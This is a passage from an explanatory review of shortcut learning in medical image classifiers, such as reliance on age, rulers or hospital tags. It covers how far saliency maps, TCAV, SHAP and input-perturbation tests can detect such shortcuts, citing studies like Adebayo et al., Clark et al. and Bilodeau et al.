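This removes the part of the vector that lies along *d*. For example, if *x* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), *x*′ is (0, 4). The analyst retrains the classifier on the new vectors and measures how much accuracy it loses. If the model also takes a table, the analyst has to remove the age column too. In the redundant model, removing age from the image features alone would not lower accuracy, because the column still supplies it.

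Removing the signs of age can make a glaucoma classifier less accurate for two reasons. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, so the classifier may use age as a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing also change the same part of the retina, so removing the signs of age may remove signs of the disease as well. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by repeating the removal on patients matched so that age can't predict the diagnosis. Any remaining loss of accuracy points to an overlap between the signs of age and disease. Because removing any direction can reduce accuracy, Sharma subtracts the loss caused by removing directions computed from randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

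The test covered six encoders for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of encoder and diagnostic task. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12, by up to 0.090. After matching on age and sex, no remaining loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the original losses. In four combinations, matching on age alone left a small but consistent loss that disappeared after matching on sex as well, so an analyst who matched only on age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for biology.

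The amount of information encoded again did not predict how much of it was used. On one set of retinal photographs, DINOv2 encoded about half as much of the variation in age as an encoder trained on retinas, but removing age and sex reduced DINOv2's performance more (by 0.090, against 0.057 for the retinal encoder).

Sharma's conclusion is less secure for small overlaps. When Sharma added an artificial overlap to real features, removing age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.125 on all patients. On matched patients, the drop was only 0.007 larger than the control's, because the retrained classifier recovered most of the lost signal from other numbers. In the opposite check, an artificial age shortcut looked like an overlap in three of six trials with one of the two encoders. The smallest dataset had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex. Sharma did not match any patients on hospital or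 camera.

Linear removal also leaves information that a more flexible model can find. After Askari and Golnari removed age, race and sex from RAD-DINO's features, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.994. So even if a linear classifier shows zero loss, a head with several layers may still use the remaining information.

Training the encoder further may also change the result. When Sharma trained part of the retinal encoder on the smallest dataset, the AUC for glaucoma stayed about the same, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

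## Whether explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

An analyst who matches patients by age, or removes age from a network's features, already suspects that age is a shortcut. Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data. The model can therefore score well in testing, and the problem can go unnoticed until the model is used at a hospital where the shortcut no longer works. Researchers often recommend explanations for catching such faults earlier. In experiments, explanations have been fairly good at confirming a visible shortcut that someone already suspected, but much worse at revealing one that nobody had thought of.

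### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They used X-rays of hands in five age categories, X-rays of knees in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand data, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

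To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they took unmarked images that the network had not assigned to the marked class, added the mark, and measured how often the network switched to that class. They called a network spurious if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it switched in fewer than 10% for every class and all three marks.

A normal network in this sense may still use the mark a little. In the worked classifier, adding a ruler raises every score by 0.5 but never moves a patient's score from below 0 to above 0, so the classifier would count as normal even though it uses the ruler.

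Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. They compared heat maps by structural similarity (SSIM) in three ways:

- Known shortcut: how closely does a spurious network's map of a marked image match an ideal map that highlights only the mark? A high value is good.
- Unknown shortcut: how similar are the maps from spurious and normal networks when the image has no mark? A high value means the map gives no warning.
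- False alarm: how similar are the maps from normal and spurious networks when the image has the mark? A high value means a normal network can look like a spurious one.

The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Mark | Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag | Unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
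| Tag | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur | Known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur | Unknown shortcut | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur | False alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix table that appears to show the same comparison has values from 0.49 to 0.92.

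Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a tag that is absent from the image, but their numbers are ambiguous. They describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the maps from spurious and normal networks did differ. But the paper doesn't report how much the maps of two normal networks differ, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs. In any case, an analyst with only one network has no normal network to compare it with.

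False alarms were a serious problem even for the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71), so a bright tag on the map was not evidence that the network had learned the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the analyst chooses. The analyst collects images that contain the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other images, and checks whether moving in that direction raises the score. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two but missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious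 and normal networks.

### What 200 people concluded

The same researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The predictions came with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or no explanation. The median ratings were:

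| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Heat maps may have helped a little, since the spurious model's median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation. But a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and adding a warning did not lower it further. People who saw influential training images rated both models 3, so being more cautious did not help them tell the models apart.

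About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. Radiologists might be better at recognizing a hospital tag on an X-ray as a shortcut, because they know the tag has no medical meaning, but the study did not test this.

An unhelpful map can also be worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions. Participants who saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the image, which contained no information about the classifier, did worse than those who saw no explanation.

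### Highlighted marks without a learned shortcut

More recent work confirms the problem of false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help to predict the label. The third had no watermarks.

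Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The heat maps did not reveal this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, but not Grad-CAM. The watermarked area typically got about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between the first two groups of networks.

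Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image. Their results are strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove a network learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images, which fell to 0.85 on images where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affected their output, so a faithful map could highlight it.

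Another of their experiments is better evidence of a fault in the methods. They reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but the gradient-based version of SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

The same ambiguity affects skin photographs. Attia and Mukherjee report that Grad-CAM++ consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of their images, and they attribute this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. The classifier could also have been using the ruler. The map alone can't show whether it was, but one can test this by removing the ruler and running the classifier again.

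### Information that only a trained detector found

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than the earlier study suggested. They also criticised that study's measures. In a test with artificial heat maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for detecting a known shortcut, but pure noise scored 0.965.

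Their alternative is to train a second classifier, the detector, to predict from an explanation whether the explained network has learned a shortcut. The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 50%. For each type of shortcut (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained the detector on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each.

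The networks classified simple shapes. With Integrated Gradients maps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time for three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was at least 98% even when the image had no mark and came from a class never linked to a mark. Learning the shortcut had evidently changed the maps of unrelated images too.

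A person probably could not extract this information by looking at the maps. Cardozo and colleagues write that the maps of these unrelated images show no obvious sign of a shortcut, although they did not test this with people. Their detector learned from labelled explanations of networks with exactly the shortcut it had to find, which an ordinary analyst would not have. Anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know what the shortcut was. A detector trained on squares and stripes would be much more useful if it also recognised a network that relied on rulers, but the main experiments used the same type of shortcut for training and testing.

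### Searching many cases at once

An unsuspected shortcut may be easier to notice as a pattern across many explanations. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) grouped the sounds that recurred in explanations of a classifier's predictions, so that people could check each group. This exposed a model that used laughter to predict applause. The equivalent for skin photographs would be to cut out the highlighted regions from many images and group those that look alike. An analyst could then notice a group made up entirely of rulers without having suspected them beforehand.

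This works only if the software can isolate the mark. Adebayo and colleagues tried a related method that divides images into segments and then groups the segments. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Looking at the training images can also help. In the worked classifier, a patient whose photograph has no ruler scores 0.5 lower than they would with one, but a heat map of that photograph can't show this because there is no ruler to highlight. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) first find the training images that most influenced a prediction. They do this by comparing the direction in which each training image would change the network's weights with the direction for the test image. They then use gradients to map which pixels of the training image contribute to the match. In their experiments,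 these maps revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps had missed.

Another approach is to generate an altered image that changes the classifier's answer, then examine what changed in the image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines such images with feedback from a teacher to correct the classifier. It reports better results than other correction methods on five datasets, and the shortcuts don't have to be known in advance. The teacher still has to recognise that a change should not have affected the answer.

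### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a more general limitation, which applies to tables as well as images. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like these two, are both complete and linear. A method is complete, as before, if its attributions add up to the difference in output between the patient and the reference. It is linear, in their sense, if, whenever the score is a sum of separate parts, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own part.

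Suppose a score depends on one laboratory value *x*. The reference is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Here are two possible models:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 4 max(0, *x* − 0.5)

| *x* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| *g*(*x*) | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both scores rise from 0 at the reference to 1 for the patient, so any complete method must give *x* an attribution of 1 in both models. But if the patient's value increases to 1.2, the first score rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.2. If other columns are added as separate terms in the sum, linearity requires the attribution of *x* to stay the same.

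An attribution of 0 can be equally misleading. The function 2*x* − 4 max(0, *x* − 0.5) is 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so the patient's value of 1 gets an attribution of 0, just as a column that the model ignores would. Yet lowering the patient's value to 0.8 would raise the score by 0.4.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the model is flexible enough. For any attribution and any behaviour near the patient's value, some model has both. Suppose an analyst uses a rule to decide from the bar whether the score will rise or fall. The rule gives the same answer for *f* and *g*, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. If the rule involves chance, its probabilities of being right about the two models add up to 1. Without further assumptions about the model, no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

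This worst-case result doesn't mean that half of all published bars point the wrong way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. For tables, simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better, but for images no method was clearly better than guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, so these tests provide little evidence about attributions for a whole object such as a ruler.

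The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the model is linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients describe it correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for a small enough change in the input. The theorem also assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, so it doesn't apply to the ruler in the worked classifier, which is either present or absent. The ruler's Shapley value of 0.5 is exactly how much the score falls without it. The theorem also excludes methods that are not complete, such as those in the framework of Taimeskhanov and Garreau, but this doesn't make them reliable.

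Later work identifies assumptions about the model that make its explanations informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. A very deep tree can treat each patient as a special case, so one patient's SHAP values don't restrict its predictions for any finite sample of other patients. A tree with at most three levels of questions can't do this because it has at most eight different outputs. Gradients also become informative if they are known to change slowly from one input to the next.

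Checking every patient's bar doesn't solve the problem either. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 for every case in the data. SHAP fills in missing features independently, so it uses the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and the construction sets those outputs to make the SHAP values 0. The example is artificial, but it shows that empty bars for a whole dataset don't prove that a model ignores a column.

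### Changing the inputs directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that might matter. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. For one feature, five random changes give a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, by their formula. For ten pixels changed together, they estimate that a similar chance requires about 20,000 runs. Suspecting a particular shortcut helps because it narrows the search to a single mark or column.

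Erasing the ruler from our patient's photograph lowers the score by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5, and the probability of melanoma from 0.88 to 0.82. The score falls by the same amount for every patient whose photograph includes a ruler. But for a younger patient whose lesion has an irregular border, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.38, which could change the diagnosis. Adding a mark to photographs of harmless moles tests whether the mark can cause false alarms. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research in which several harmless moles got a higher risk rating when they had skin markings beside them.

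These edits can make photographs unrealistic. The filled-in patch may have a visible edge, and a pasted ruler may cover part of the lesion. A useful control is to erase a patch of plain skin of the same size, which should leave the score unchanged. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses an image generator to add or remove one feature of a lesion, and notes that the test is valid only if little else changes. The study also includes classifiers trained to detect a single feature and one trained on shuffled labels, so the correct result is known for each. An analyst could check a ruler test the same way, using one classifier trained to rely on rulers and another trained on images without them.

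**The analyst can change one column.** Changing our patient's age to "not over 60" lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the model relies on the age column for this patient. A table entry is easy to change without affecting the rest of the input, so this test suits columns such as a hospital code or scanner model. For a numerical column, the analyst should try several values, because a model can give the same score at two values but not between them, as the last function above does at 0 and 1.

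The altered row may describe a patient who could not exist, or it may contradict the photograph. An unchanged score is also inconclusive if the image supplies the same information as the altered value.

One test is to swap photographs between patients. Suppose our patient swaps with a younger patient whose photograph shows a regular border and no ruler. Our patient's score falls 3 points, from 2 to −1, and the other patient's rises 2 points, from −2 to 0, so the photograph's effect depends on the table row. Both photographs are real, so there are no editing marks, but the border and the ruler change together and the test can't separate their effects. The swap may also pair an older person's sun-damaged skin with a younger person's record. Swapping only between patients of the same age and sex avoids this, but then the test can't show whether the model reads age or sex from the image.

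A variation of this test can suggest shortcuts that nobody suspected. The analyst combines many photographs of harmless moles with the same table row and looks at the photographs with the highest scores. If most of them contain a ruler, the analyst can erase the rulers and check whether the scores fall.

Training a new model without the photographs, without one column or with the rulers cropped out shows how much accuracy depends on that information. It doesn't show how the original model reached a particular prediction, because the new model may learn to use a substitute. Removing a whole column doesn't create unrealistic patients, but cropping may remove useful skin along with the ruler. The comparison between models should cover several training runs.

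Whether a shortcut appears to help or harm a classifier can depend on the test data. On test images where the watermark was still associated with dogs, Clark and colleagues' networks with the shortcut had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.89 for networks trained on balanced data. On balanced test images, the networks with the shortcut had an AUC of 0.79, and the others again had 0.89. An analyst with only the first kind of test data would have concluded that the watermark was useful.

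An analyst who has no particular shortcut in mind can erase the lesion from each image and check whether the classifier stays accurate. Attia and Mukherjee cite work by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers did. Something else in the photographs must have predicted the diagnosis, and likely candidates included rulers, ink markings, hair and the borders of the frame. If the model also uses a table, every patient should have the same table row during this test, because otherwise the clinical data alone could keep accuracy high. High accuracy is a reason to search the rest of the image, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because a photograph without a lesion is unlike the model's normal inputs and the surrounding skin may contain real evidence such as sun damage.
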